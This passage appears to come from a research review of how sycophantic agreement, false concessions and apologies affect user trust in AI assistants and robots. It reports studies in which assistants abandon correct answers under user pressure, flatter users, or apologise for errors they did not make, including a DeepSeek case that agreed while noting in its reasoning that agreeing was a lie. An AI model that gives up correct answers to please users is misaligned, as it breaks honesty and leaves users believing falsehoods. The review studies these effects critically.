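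Even 58% probably overstates how much people relied on the agreeable chatbot, because when a chatbot endorses whatever the user guesses, following it and ignoring it lead to the same final answer. Of the 29 people who followed it throughout, 16 never saw the correct answers, yet 15 of those 16 said afterwards that its replies were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said the problem was that it kept agreeing with them.

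Like reliance, trust ratings fell among people with the agreeable chatbot and rose among people with the standard one, though no questionnaire item changed by more than one point out of five. Carro concludes that agreeing with users reduces their trust in a chatbot, whether or not they can check its answers.

The ratings only partly support that conclusion. Among people with the agreeable chatbot, trust fell significantly if they saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance alone, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. With about 25 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether seeing the answers caused this difference. The written comments suggest that many people saw through the chatbot without help.

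Carro acknowledges that the agreeable chatbot's flattery was extreme, so the study can't separate people's reaction to the gushing tone from their reaction to the agreement. Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because the chatbot had malfunctioned and prioritised accuracy. That malfunction could happen in only one of the two groups, so the groups compared were no longer strictly randomised.

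Participants may also have distrusted this particular chatbot more than assistants in general. In the agreeable group, 38% said they would use language models again under different conditions, for instance with standard ChatGPT. And because the chatbot agreed from the start, nobody saw it retract a right answer.

### Agreement with and without praise

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested the effects of tone and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. They chose the topic because opinions on it were fairly evenly split. The chatbot first gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's view. It then either argued only for the participant's side or kept presenting both sides. Its tone was either neutral and professional or warm, with praise such as "You're absolutely right!"

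This experiment comes slightly closer to testing a false concession than most, because the opening overview let participants see the chatbot move from a balanced position to their own. But the chatbot had no right answer to abandon, and the version that Sun and Wang call "consistent" presented pros and cons instead of defending a claim.

Participants rated how artificial, insincere and eager to please the chatbot seemed. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

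| Tone | Took the participant's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |

When its tone was neutral, the chatbot seemed more authentic if it took the participant's side, but when it praised the participant, taking their side made it seem less authentic. This reversal was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings. The paper also reports the difference among people who received praise as significant, but the published standard errors suggest that neither that difference nor the one in the neutral tone would be significant on its own by the usual test. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that praise changes how authentic a chatbot seems when it agrees, but only weak evidence that neutral agreement makes it seem more authentic.

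The evidence about trust is less direct. People who found the chatbot authentic also tended to trust it, and Sun and Wang inferred from a statistical model that tone and agreement affected trust by changing how authentic the chatbot seemed. But participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so trusting the chatbot could also have made people more likely to rate it as authentic.

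The result for annoyance was stronger. Participants felt more irritated and looked harder for flaws when the chatbot kept giving both sides than when it took their side (average scores of 2.75 and 2.09). Presenting the other side is a mild form of disagreement, so an assistant that flatly told the user in the seasons example that distance was the wrong explanation might annoy people more.

Participants' comments help explain the role of praise. Among people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. By contrast, a man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points, not because of its programming. The seasons user could easily draw the same conclusion from a calm concession.

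Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes towards self-driving cars. 73% of people with the neutral, agreeable chatbot kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 57% of those with the neutral, two-sided one. But these figures include people whose views didn't change, so they don't show that agreement strengthened anyone's opinion.

### An accurate assistant that users liked less

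Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the firm persona, which they call "objective", to put accuracy ahead of agreement, correct errors directly, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The default persona had no special instructions. They told the mildly agreeable persona to affirm the user before raising any concern, and to treat an objection as a strong reason to move towards the user's view. The strongly agreeable persona had instructions to assume the user knew better and back down whenever the user objected.

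The researchers first tested the personas in 3,160 TruthfulQA conversations, in which a simulated user kept challenging their answers. By the end, only 8.7% of the strongly agreeable persona's answers were correct. On a general knowledge test without this pressure, all four personas scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the agreeable persona knew about as much as the firm one but gave up its answers when challenged.

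The firm persona still changed its answer within the first two turns in 29% of conversations, and 81.9% of its final answers were correct. So in at least a tenth of conversations, it must have changed its answer and finished with the right one, either by correcting an error or by returning to its original answer.

Next, 200 people each discussed the three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the personas. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how respectfully the assistant treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation. The table shows the results alongside accuracy on the TruthfulQA test, which these participants never saw. The gaps in respect and satisfaction are adjusted for topic and people's initial views.

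| Persona | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with firm | Satisfaction, compared with firm | Discussions after which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 81.9% | – | – | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 9.7% |

The firm persona scored significantly lower than the other three personas on respect and satisfaction. Its average trust rating was 3.73, significantly below the default's 4.26 but well above the midpoint of 3, so people generally trusted it.

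The agreeable personas did not score significantly better than the default on any of these ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that extra sycophancy doesn't make an ordinary chatbot more popular. The default may already have been agreeable enough. On a set of questions about language research, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the firm persona and about 50% expected from a neutral model.

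The results on confidence are less certain. Participants were significantly more likely to lose confidence in their opinion after talking to the firm persona than to the default. But the overall test across the four personas just missed significance once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (p = 0.056). If each persona had about a quarter of the 597 discussions, confidence fell in roughly 21 discussions with the firm persona and 5 with the default. Confidence also fell more often with the strongly agreeable persona than with the default, which is hard to explain if agreement protects people's confidence. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points out of 5, with no significant difference between personas.

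The personas also did not differ in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in 36% to 39% of discussions. People moved further from the neutral point on the scale in 19% of discussions with the firm persona and in 26% to 28% with the others. The firm persona may have kept people from becoming more extreme, but the paper reports no test of whether these percentages differ by more than chance.

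In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from a persona. Those with the firm persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly agreeable one. An AI grader scored the revised drafts between 0.24 and 0.34 points higher than the originals on a scale from 0 to 5, but final quality did not differ significantly between personas. People presumably had less reason to resent criticism of an email than of their opinions, but Naveed and Fain don't report ratings of the assistant for this task.

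The study's main finding is an "accuracy-approval gap", but it measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user, and approval in policy discussions that had no correct answer. No participant saw the firm persona defend a correct fact or an agreeable persona abandon one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer an assistant that gives them wrong facts.

### Two departures from the same default

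Carro found that people trusted a standard chatbot more than an extremely agreeable one, while Naveed and Fain found that people trusted a standard chatbot more than a firm one. Much of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears if people like the moderate agreeableness of ordinary assistants and object to large departures from it in either direction.

But other differences between the experiments must matter too. Naveed and Fain's strongly agreeable persona had instructions similar to those of Carro's chatbot, including validating the user and never contradicting them, yet people did not trust it significantly less than the default. Sun and Wang's participants found the version that combined praise with agreement the least authentic of the four.

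One difference between the studies is the wording of their questions. Sun and Wang asked whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please its users, which invites people to think about its motives. Naveed and Fain asked whether it had treated the user's viewpoint respectfully. Someone could easily answer yes to both. The seasons user, for example, might think that the assistant was polite to concede but did so only to end the argument.

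People may also judge agreement differently once they have something to compare it with. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 31 people worked through three moral dilemmas, each with a different style of assistant. One praised the participant's choice, one did not challenge it, and one laid out both sides. Participants felt supported by the first two but found those conversations unproductive. The third made them uncomfortable at first, but they came to see it as more useful. Naveed and Fain's participants each met only one persona, and a satisfaction rating taken straight after a chat may mostly capture the initial discomfort.

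The agreeable styles in that study also raised people's confidence in their choices by 8 or 9 points out of 100, compared with 5 for the balanced style. People changed their choice in only 3.2% of sessions. A user can therefore find an assistant's agreement somewhat empty and still become more confident in their own view.

### Whether the user can see the error

An assistant that gives way can keep a user's trust more easily if the user never finds out it was wrong. In Carro's experiment, trust ratings fell significantly only among people who saw the correct answers, although the comments suggest that agreeing too readily can also make users suspicious of a chatbot.

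*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that visible errors lowered an assistant's ratings. Participants rated an assistant that always argued for wrong answers 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for a helpful one. But the unreliable assistant still persuaded them in 61% of the final trials in which it disagreed with them, so an assistant can influence users even when they rate it poorly.

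After a false concession, the user sees that the answer changed but not that the new answer is wrong. If the seasons user later learns that the tilt is the right explanation, they will realize that the assistant first gave the right answer and then abandoned it. Carro's participants never made this kind of discovery, which might damage trust more than a plain error would.

### What tone can explain

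Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the firm persona's disagreement or its manner. That persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep replies brief and not soften corrections too much, while the agreeable personas were instructed to be warm and supportive. Some of the lost respect may therefore come from a curt style, which an assistant could change without giving up its answer.

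Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, provide some evidence that an assistant can hold a position while being accommodating in manner. They randomly assigned 616 people in Britain either to record their views on feminism by themselves or to discuss them aloud with GPT-4o, for about ten minutes. Some versions of the model were told to maintain that feminism had gone too far, or not far enough, whatever the user thought. Even so, 87% of the conversations with these versions counted as sycophantic, because the model validated the user or softened its disagreement so much that it barely challenged them.

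People in sycophantic conversations enjoyed them more, felt more in agreement with the assistant and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not move further than other people's. These are correlations, and the comparison group was small, since only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The model may also have agreed more with people who were easier to agree with. Still, the results suggest that users can feel an assistant is on their side while it argues for a different position.

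Tone doesn't seem to matter in every setting. In the study of personal conflicts (Cheng, 2025, preprint), people placed more trust in the AI that endorsed them and were keener to use it again. A warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to the AI's effect on their judgments. Someone describing a quarrel may want support so much that its style hardly matters.

A false concession also includes an apology, whose wording could affect trust separately from the agreement. Praise might also seem more sincere from an assistant that has just disagreed with the user than from one that has flattered them throughout, because the first has shown that it can disagree, but none of these experiments tested that.

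### Facts and opinions

Carro's experiment and Naveed and Fain's differ most in what people were talking about. Repeating a user's guess about when Napoleon died doesn't help them, but a user discussing the four-day week may treat agreement as a sign of good judgment, because there is no answer to check it against.

In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) found that people rated an assistant as more trustworthy, competent and warm when its position matched their own. In the study, 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a debatable question, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment, with a version of GPT-5 that took a fixed position for or against. The researchers assigned the position at random, so the assistant wasn't adapting to anyone, and participants never saw it change its mind, which could have made them suspicious. They trusted it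 less when it disagreed with them, even though the questions were matters of opinion and disagreeing was not an error.

None of these experiments directly compared questions of fact with questions of opinion. Carro's study also differed from Naveed and Fain's in model, date and task, any of which could have contributed to the different results. A simple experiment could give the same firm and agreeable assistants to people with both kinds of question and collect ratings for each kind.

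A dispute about the seasons resembles both kinds of conversation. The user begins like one of Carro's participants, wanting to know something that has a right answer. By the time they object, they have a position to defend, and may react to disagreement much as people did when discussing plastics or self-driving cars. If so, they will probably find an assistant that holds firm less respectful and less pleasant to talk to. Whether they also trust it less may depend on how much they still want to know the answer.

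## What does apologising do to trust when no error was made?

When the assistant apologises for saying that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, it admits to a mistake it didn't make. Psychologists study apologies as a form of trust repair, which Esterwood and Robert (2022) define as an effort to restore trust after an "actual or perceived" violation. The user who disputes the assistant's answer does perceive a violation, so the assistant may need to regain some trust. But most research on trust repair concerns real failures.

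In most of the experiments, participants see a person or machine fail, or hear one accused of failing. The person or machine then apologises, denies the failure, explains it or promises to do better, and participants rate their trust or decide whether to rely on the same partner again. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment in which 164 people worked in a virtual environment with a robot that loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt. The researchers had programmed the robot to pick up a few wrong boxes and then make one of four statements.

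| Strategy | The robot's statement |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" |

The denial was false because the robot had picked the wrong box. An assistant that maintains that Earth's tilt causes the seasons also denies making an error, but its denial is true. Poor results for robots that deny real failures therefore don't show how people would react to an assistant that defends a right answer and explains it. During the dispute, however, the user in the seasons example can't tell whether the assistant's denial is true.

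### Why admitting to incompetence costs less than admitting to dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a filmed job interview. In it, a recruiter told the candidate that her references had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. Depending on the version, the references said she had done this because she knew too little about the tax code (a failure of competence) or on purpose (a failure of integrity). The candidate either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

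An unproven accusation can do a lot of damage, even to someone who did nothing wrong. A pilot study with 71 other students measured the effect of the recruiter's accusation before the candidate replied. Although the recruiter had no proof, the charge of incompetence cut ratings of the candidate's competence from 5.64 to 2.68 out of 7, and the charge of dishonesty cut ratings of her integrity from 5.11 to 2.14.

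In the first main study, with 200 students, apologising worked better than denial after a charge of incompetence, but worse after a charge of dishonesty. A candidate accused of incompetence scored 5.32 for integrity and 4.56 for the likelihood of getting the job after apologising, compared with 4.27 and 4.22 after denying the charge. A candidate accused of dishonesty scored 2.73 and 3.57 after apologising, compared with 4.39 and 4.45 after denying it. *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.) reports that experiments have consistently found that apologising can lose more trust than denying when the charge concerns integrity.

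The apology for incompetence mainly made the candidate seem more honest, and didn't make her seem any more competent. She scored 4.56 for competence when she apologised and 4.46 when she denied the charge.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that an apology lowers trust by confirming guilt but also raises it by signalling an intention to do better. People assume that skilled workers sometimes do poor work but that honest people never cheat, so admitting to one error damages trust only a little, while admitting to one fraud damages it a lot.

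A user who says "The tilt is wrong" is accusing the assistant of incompetence, so the assistant should lose little trust by apologising. But the loss may depend on how sure the user is. Someone who is 95% sure that distance causes the seasons already thinks the assistant was almost certainly wrong, so they learn little from the apology. Someone who is 60% sure still gives the assistant a 40% chance of having been right, and the apology could remove most of that chance. By this reasoning, concessions should hurt the assistant's reputation for competence most among users who were least sure it was wrong.

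### When the accused turns out to be innocent

Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 444 students, who also read a memo about an official investigation after watching the interview. The memo confirmed the charge for some students and cleared the candidate for others. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Charge and finding | Likely to hire, if she apologised | Likely to hire, if she denied it | Integrity, if she apologised | Integrity, if she denied it |
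|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Incompetence, innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 | 3.39 | 5.30 |

Averaged over both charges, guilty candidates did better if they apologised, and innocent ones did better if they denied the charge. But the harm from a needless apology came almost entirely from the dishonesty charge. Apologising lowered an innocent candidate's score on the hiring question by 1.29 points when she was accused of fraud, but by only 0.11 when she was accused of not knowing the tax code, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

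On these figures, anyone who wants good ratings has a strong reason to apologise for apparent incompetence. Suppose someone accused of a mistake doesn't know whether they made it, and the truth will come out later. A needless apology lowers their rating by 0.11 points, and a false denial lowers it by 1.36. Apologising therefore gives a better expected rating if the chance that they made the mistake is above 0.11 / (0.11 + 1.36), or about 7%. For a charge of dishonesty, the threshold is about 51%. If the people whose ratings help train assistants react as these students did, training would reward apologies even for answers that are probably right. Kim and colleagues worried that people in workplaces would face the same temptation.

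The memo's wording may have made a needless apology seem less harmful than it is. The memo reported no evidence of "malfeasance", which suggests deliberate wrongdoing. Students could have accepted that finding and still believed that the candidate had made an honest slip, as she said, so her apology wouldn't have seemed false to them. A user who looks up the seasons gets much clearer evidence that the assistant had made no error. The candidate's needless apology also hurt nobody else, whereas the assistant's comes with a wrong answer that the user may go on believing.

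### How well robots' apologies work

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I don't believe you*, adapted the design for a robot that broke a promise during a competitive game, again testing both apology and denial after each kind of violation. Denial may work less well for robots than for people. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed in competence or integrity.

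Studies have found mixed results on whether robots' apologies repair trust. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) lists three earlier studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they didn't. Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared some form of trust repair with none. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations did best. The overall effect of repair was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it too small to be useful in practice.

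Some individual experiments are more encouraging about repairing trust. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all restored some trust. Results differ on where a robot should place the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which robots regained more trust by apologising and blaming themselves than by denying the failure. But in an experiment by Bai and Chen, summarised in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that had strayed from a person's directions regained the most trust by blaming outside factors.

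Averaging several kinds of trust may obscure part of what an apology does. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that apologies largely restored how people felt about interacting with a robot, but only partly restored their belief in its abilities. The result for the job candidate was similar, in that her apology improved her reputation for honesty but left her reputation for competence about the same as a denial would have.

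The same robot study found that on information tasks, trust recovered more when the robot was open about its evidence, such as by showing a photo or a confidence score. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation worked best after repeated violations. Both methods are useful after a real error. In a false concession, however, "evidence" would mean facts that seem to favour the distance theory, and "compensation" might mean a longer and more careful explanation of it. A more thorough attempt to make amends would therefore give the user more reasons to believe something false.

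### Apologies that wear out

Trust gets harder to repair as failures accumulate. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises by a robot that failed repeatedly, and none fully restored trust after three violations, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). *When Robots Say No* points out that the failures may have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. But in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, even two errors made people less willing to give a robot more work.

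False concessions could make an assistant seem to fail repeatedly even when its first answers were all correct. If a user wrongly corrected it three times and it apologised each time, the user would think it had made three errors. The robots in these experiments got their poor reputations from real errors.

Promises add another risk, because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs, according to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI*. Suppose the assistant apologises for saying that Earth's tilt causes the seasons and promises not to make that mistake again. Unless it keeps a memory of the dispute, it will probably give the same answer if the user asks again in a new conversation. Both answers would be correct, but the user would see a repeated error and a broken promise.

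### When to apologise

An apology may also fail to affect what people do next because it comes at the wrong time. In an online simulation in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), people followed a robot through an office to a meeting room. The robot took either a direct route or a needless detour through another room. A fire alarm then went off, and people had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

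When the robot had taken the direct route, 71% of people followed it to the exit, compared with 24% after a detour with no apology. An apology or promise immediately after the detour made no significant difference. But when the robot waited until the alarm to apologise or make a promise, people followed it about as often as if it had taken the direct route. Telling them "This exit is closer" also worked, even though it was not clearly true and nobody tried to check.

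The case for waiting is stronger for promises than for apologies. A late promise did significantly better than an early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between late and early apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. This left only 25 to 41 people in each group that read a message. People who remember an apology may also be more easily swayed by it.

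A follow-up experiment, *When should a robot apologize?*, again found that late repair worked better, though without an emergency people seemed to choose at random. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with advice from a chat-based assistant. Their trust rose when the assistant admitted mistakes, but here early admissions tended to work better.

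The seasons user gets the apology right after objecting, but next decides whether to rely on the assistant only when another question comes up. If the user behaves like the people in the office simulation, the apology will be pleasant but do little to make them rely on the next answer. However, the LEGO experiment is closer to a chat, and it suggests that an early apology might help.

### Robots that take the blame

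An assistant that says "I was wrong" takes the blame, whereas one that holds firm implies that the user is wrong. Experiments with robots suggest that people much prefer the one that takes the blame. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed badly, then blamed the participant, itself or the team. People liked the self-blaming robot best and reacted strongly against the one that blamed them. *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction* (Kaniarasu and Steinfeld, 2014) compared the same three targets of blame and found that the choice affected trust. According to a later summary in *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021), people seemed to trust the robot less when it blamed them, even when it was unclear who was responsible.

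Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested false self-blame directly. They had 60 people each play a counting game with Pepper, a humanoid robot, then showed a rigged scoreboard that put every team in sixth place and listed either the participant or Pepper as the weaker player. Pepper said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job", and the scoreboard contradicted this for half the participants.

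In a second round, participants judged whether black or white covered more of each picture. Pepper disagreed with them on four out of five pictures, and they could keep their answer or switch to Pepper's. The study could therefore measure reliance as well as trust after the robot had blamed itself.

| Outcome | Effect of Pepper blaming itself instead of the participant |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness as a social partner | Higher (p = 0.005) |
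| Friendliness | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Willingness to work together again | Higher (p = 0.012) |
| Reliability of its performance | No significant difference (p = 0.135) |
| Switching to its answers | No significant difference (p = 0.068) |

The accuracy of the blame made no significant overall difference to any of these outcomes. Participants tended to find Pepper friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, though this fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), and a few said "awww" when it took the blame. So people didn't seem to hold a plainly false admission against it.

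With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable penalty for false blame. It also had no group in which Pepper blamed nobody, so self-blame may have raised trust, or blaming the participant may have lowered it. Participants didn't yet know that the ranking was rigged, so they had reason to believe the team had done badly. When Pepper wrongly blamed itself, it seemed to be covering for its partner's poor score, which may have looked gracious. Pepper did not withdraw a right answer or leave its partner with a wrong one.

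People disliked Pepper's criticism even when the scoreboard supported it, so an assistant that holds firm may be resented even when it is right. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people may also see a robot that rejects or ignores their feedback as lacking benevolence, a kind of violation that robot researchers had not explicitly studied. However, "you are doing a bad job" is an unusually blunt thing to say to a partner, and an assistant can dispute the distance theory without criticising the person who holds it.

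### If the user never learns the truth

A user who still believes the distance theory will think the assistant made an ordinary error and then apologised for it. The studies of people and the studies of robots both suggest that this user will find the assistant more honest and friendlier than if it had flatly denied the error, but no more competent.

The apology probably won't restore the assistant's reputation for competence to its level before the objection. The students rated the job candidate 5.64 for competence before the accusation and 4.56 after the apology, though different students gave the two ratings. If the seasons user reacted similarly, the assistant would lose about a point out of 7 despite having answered correctly. The user's trust would then be less well calibrated, and they might reject good advice on the next question.

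### If the user does learn the truth

Suppose the user later reads that Australia has its summer in December and works out that the assistant's tilt explanation was right. The user now knows that the assistant hadn't made the error it apologised for. Judging by the candidate who needlessly apologised for incompetence, the apology alone should reduce trust very little. But the user also learns that the assistant really did fail when it gave up a right answer and endorsed a wrong one.

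How much trust the assistant loses will depend on how the user interprets the apology. The user may think the assistant rechecked its answer and got confused, which is another failure of competence, or that it knew the answer and agreed to please them, which looks more like dishonesty. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), partners who explained a violation as an error regained trust in their ability, benevolence and integrity, while those who explained it as a choice regained trust only in their ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

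Promises may not help much after deception either. Robinette and colleagues describe an earlier trust game in which people forgave a partner's honest mistakes after a promise to do better, but did not forgive deliberate deception. A user who could see the assistant's reasoning could find strong evidence of deception. In the stoplight conversation recorded by Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, and then agreed. The assistant would then have to apologise for its earlier apology as well as for the wrong answer.

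Users' own part in the dispute could make them more or less forgiving. The seasons user wrongly accused the assistant, whereas the students who judged the job candidate had not accused her of anything. Some users may feel embarrassed and excuse an assistant that only did what they pressed it to do. Others may blame it for failing to correct them, since people tend to credit themselves for success and blame others for failure. Users who had asked the assistant to check their reasoning would have the best grounds for complaint.

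## How do users judge chatbots that apologise or correct themselves?

In most experiments on chatbot apologies, the chatbot was wrong. These experiments show how people react to the wording of an apology and to an assistant that corrects itself, both of which are part of a false concession. No published study appears to have compared an apologetic chatbot with an unapologetic one when the first answer was right.

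### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, it cited an article that didn't exist. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked problem solving and teamwork. Alice pointed out each problem, and participants chose between two replies that made the same correction but apologised differently.

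The bare apology was "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a reason for the error, such as failing to account for a time difference. The empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused.

| Chatbot's error | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, bare | All three |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, bare | None |
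| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, bare | Empathic beat both of the others |

When people chose the explanatory apology, about half said they appreciated the explanation. When they rejected it, 19% said it contained unnecessary information and 12% said it made excuses or shifted the blame. The career conversation prompted the second complaint because the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data. People who chose the bare apology mostly liked that it was short.

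Preferences also varied between users. People who enjoyed casual chats with chatbots favoured empathic apologies, and people who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour favoured explanations. Less predictably, people who thought chatbots had fewer mental abilities were also more likely to choose the empathic apology.

The booking error is the closest of the three to the seasons dispute. If the user in that dispute has similar tastes, they will prefer an apology that gives a reason, such as "I overlooked how the Earth's distance from the Sun changes". But the assistant overlooked nothing, so it would have to invent a reason, which would repeat the false theory. In a false concession, the most popular kind of apology could therefore be the most misleading.

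Participants could not independently check the booking time either. They saw only Alice's doubt and the chatbot's admission, and the conversation could have read the same if Alice had been mistaken.

Every reply in the experiment contained an apology and a successful correction, and every conversation ended with Alice thanking the chatbot. The experiment therefore can't show whether apologising is better than giving the right time without an apology.

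### Apologising compared with saying nothing

Studies that included a chatbot that made no apology had mixed results. In the LEGO experiment, people trusted an assistant more if it admitted its mistakes than if it made no attempt at repair. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two studies in which people estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then made an obvious error, and then either apologised or did nothing. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. After an error and an apology, the weight of advice, a measure of reliance, fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. The summary is secondhand and written for businesses, so the details are less certain than the general result.

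For the weight estimates, people relied on the AI more after it blamed outside factors, such as a lack of similar images in its data, than after it blamed its own limitations. That seems to conflict with *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a 2022 online study in which 37 people thought an AI agent more intelligent and likeable when it accepted the blame and apologised sincerely than when it blamed others. The results may differ because people like an adviser that takes responsibility but more readily follow one whose ability they still believe in.

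TU Dortmund reports another experiment, in which 261 people interacted with a conversational agent that failed and then tried to regain their trust, either in a human-like way or by explaining its output. Both approaches restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the agent after an explanation.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot takes back a false claim. They recruited 120 people, although their statistical tests imply that the analysis covered about 102. Each participant spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or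 from a web page.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) | Fall in belief in the myth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The three corrections changed beliefs by similar amounts, but Drew earned significantly higher ratings for both trustworthiness and expertise by making the correction itself.

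Many participants treated the self-correction as evidence of good character. One said that Drew's willingness to check its own statements "makes him appear more honest", and another said that people who correct their mistakes "will always earn more of my respect and trust". Some thought Drew had made the original claim in good faith. Others took the correction as a sign that Drew was learning, and one said that small errors made it "feel more real".

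Reactions could be much harsher when someone else exposed the error. One participant, who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry, decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that self-correction left Drew with more credibility than outside correction did. Participants rated Drew's credibility only at the end, and the experiment had no comparison group in which Drew made no error, or in which the error went uncorrected. Self-correction may therefore have limited the damage without preventing it. It also let Drew present accurate evidence about spinach or sleep, which could have raised its expertise ratings whether or not people admired the admission.

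An earlier study by Bluvstein and colleagues did compare agents that corrected their own errors with agents that made none. According to Sen and Lee, the self-correcting agents seemed more humanlike and capable. The study used practical tasks, with no friendly conversation beforehand.

### Could a false concession earn credit for honesty?

If users admire an assistant for correcting itself, they may also admire it for a false concession, which looks the same to someone who doesn't know the answer. The seasons user could think the assistant more honest because it gave up a correct answer. This is an inference from experiments in which the chatbot's correction was true, and nobody appears to have tested whether false corrections have the same effect.

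The effect might be larger for people who feel close to their assistant. When Drew made the correction, participants who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). There was almost no such relationship when the web page or Dr. Kerry made the correction. Each group had only about 34 people, so this is tentative, but it suggests that a false concession could influence people who use an assistant as a companion more than those who use it as a search engine.

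There are also reasons to expect users to give less credit for a false concession. Drew raised the correction unprompted, which suggests it can notice errors, while the seasons assistant changes its answer only after the user objects. Drew also argued against something it had encouraged participants to believe, whereas a conceding assistant tells users what they already think, which can look like flattery.

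Users may see a changed answer as a sign of incompetence rather than honesty. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five people worked on a logic puzzle with interfaces that showed several conflicting responses from a language model. Three came to doubt that the model could handle logical reasoning. Another said the differences helped them judge how far to trust it, since a single answer would have given them no reason for doubt. But the conflicting answers came with no apology or explanation, either of which might have made the inconsistency seem more forgivable.

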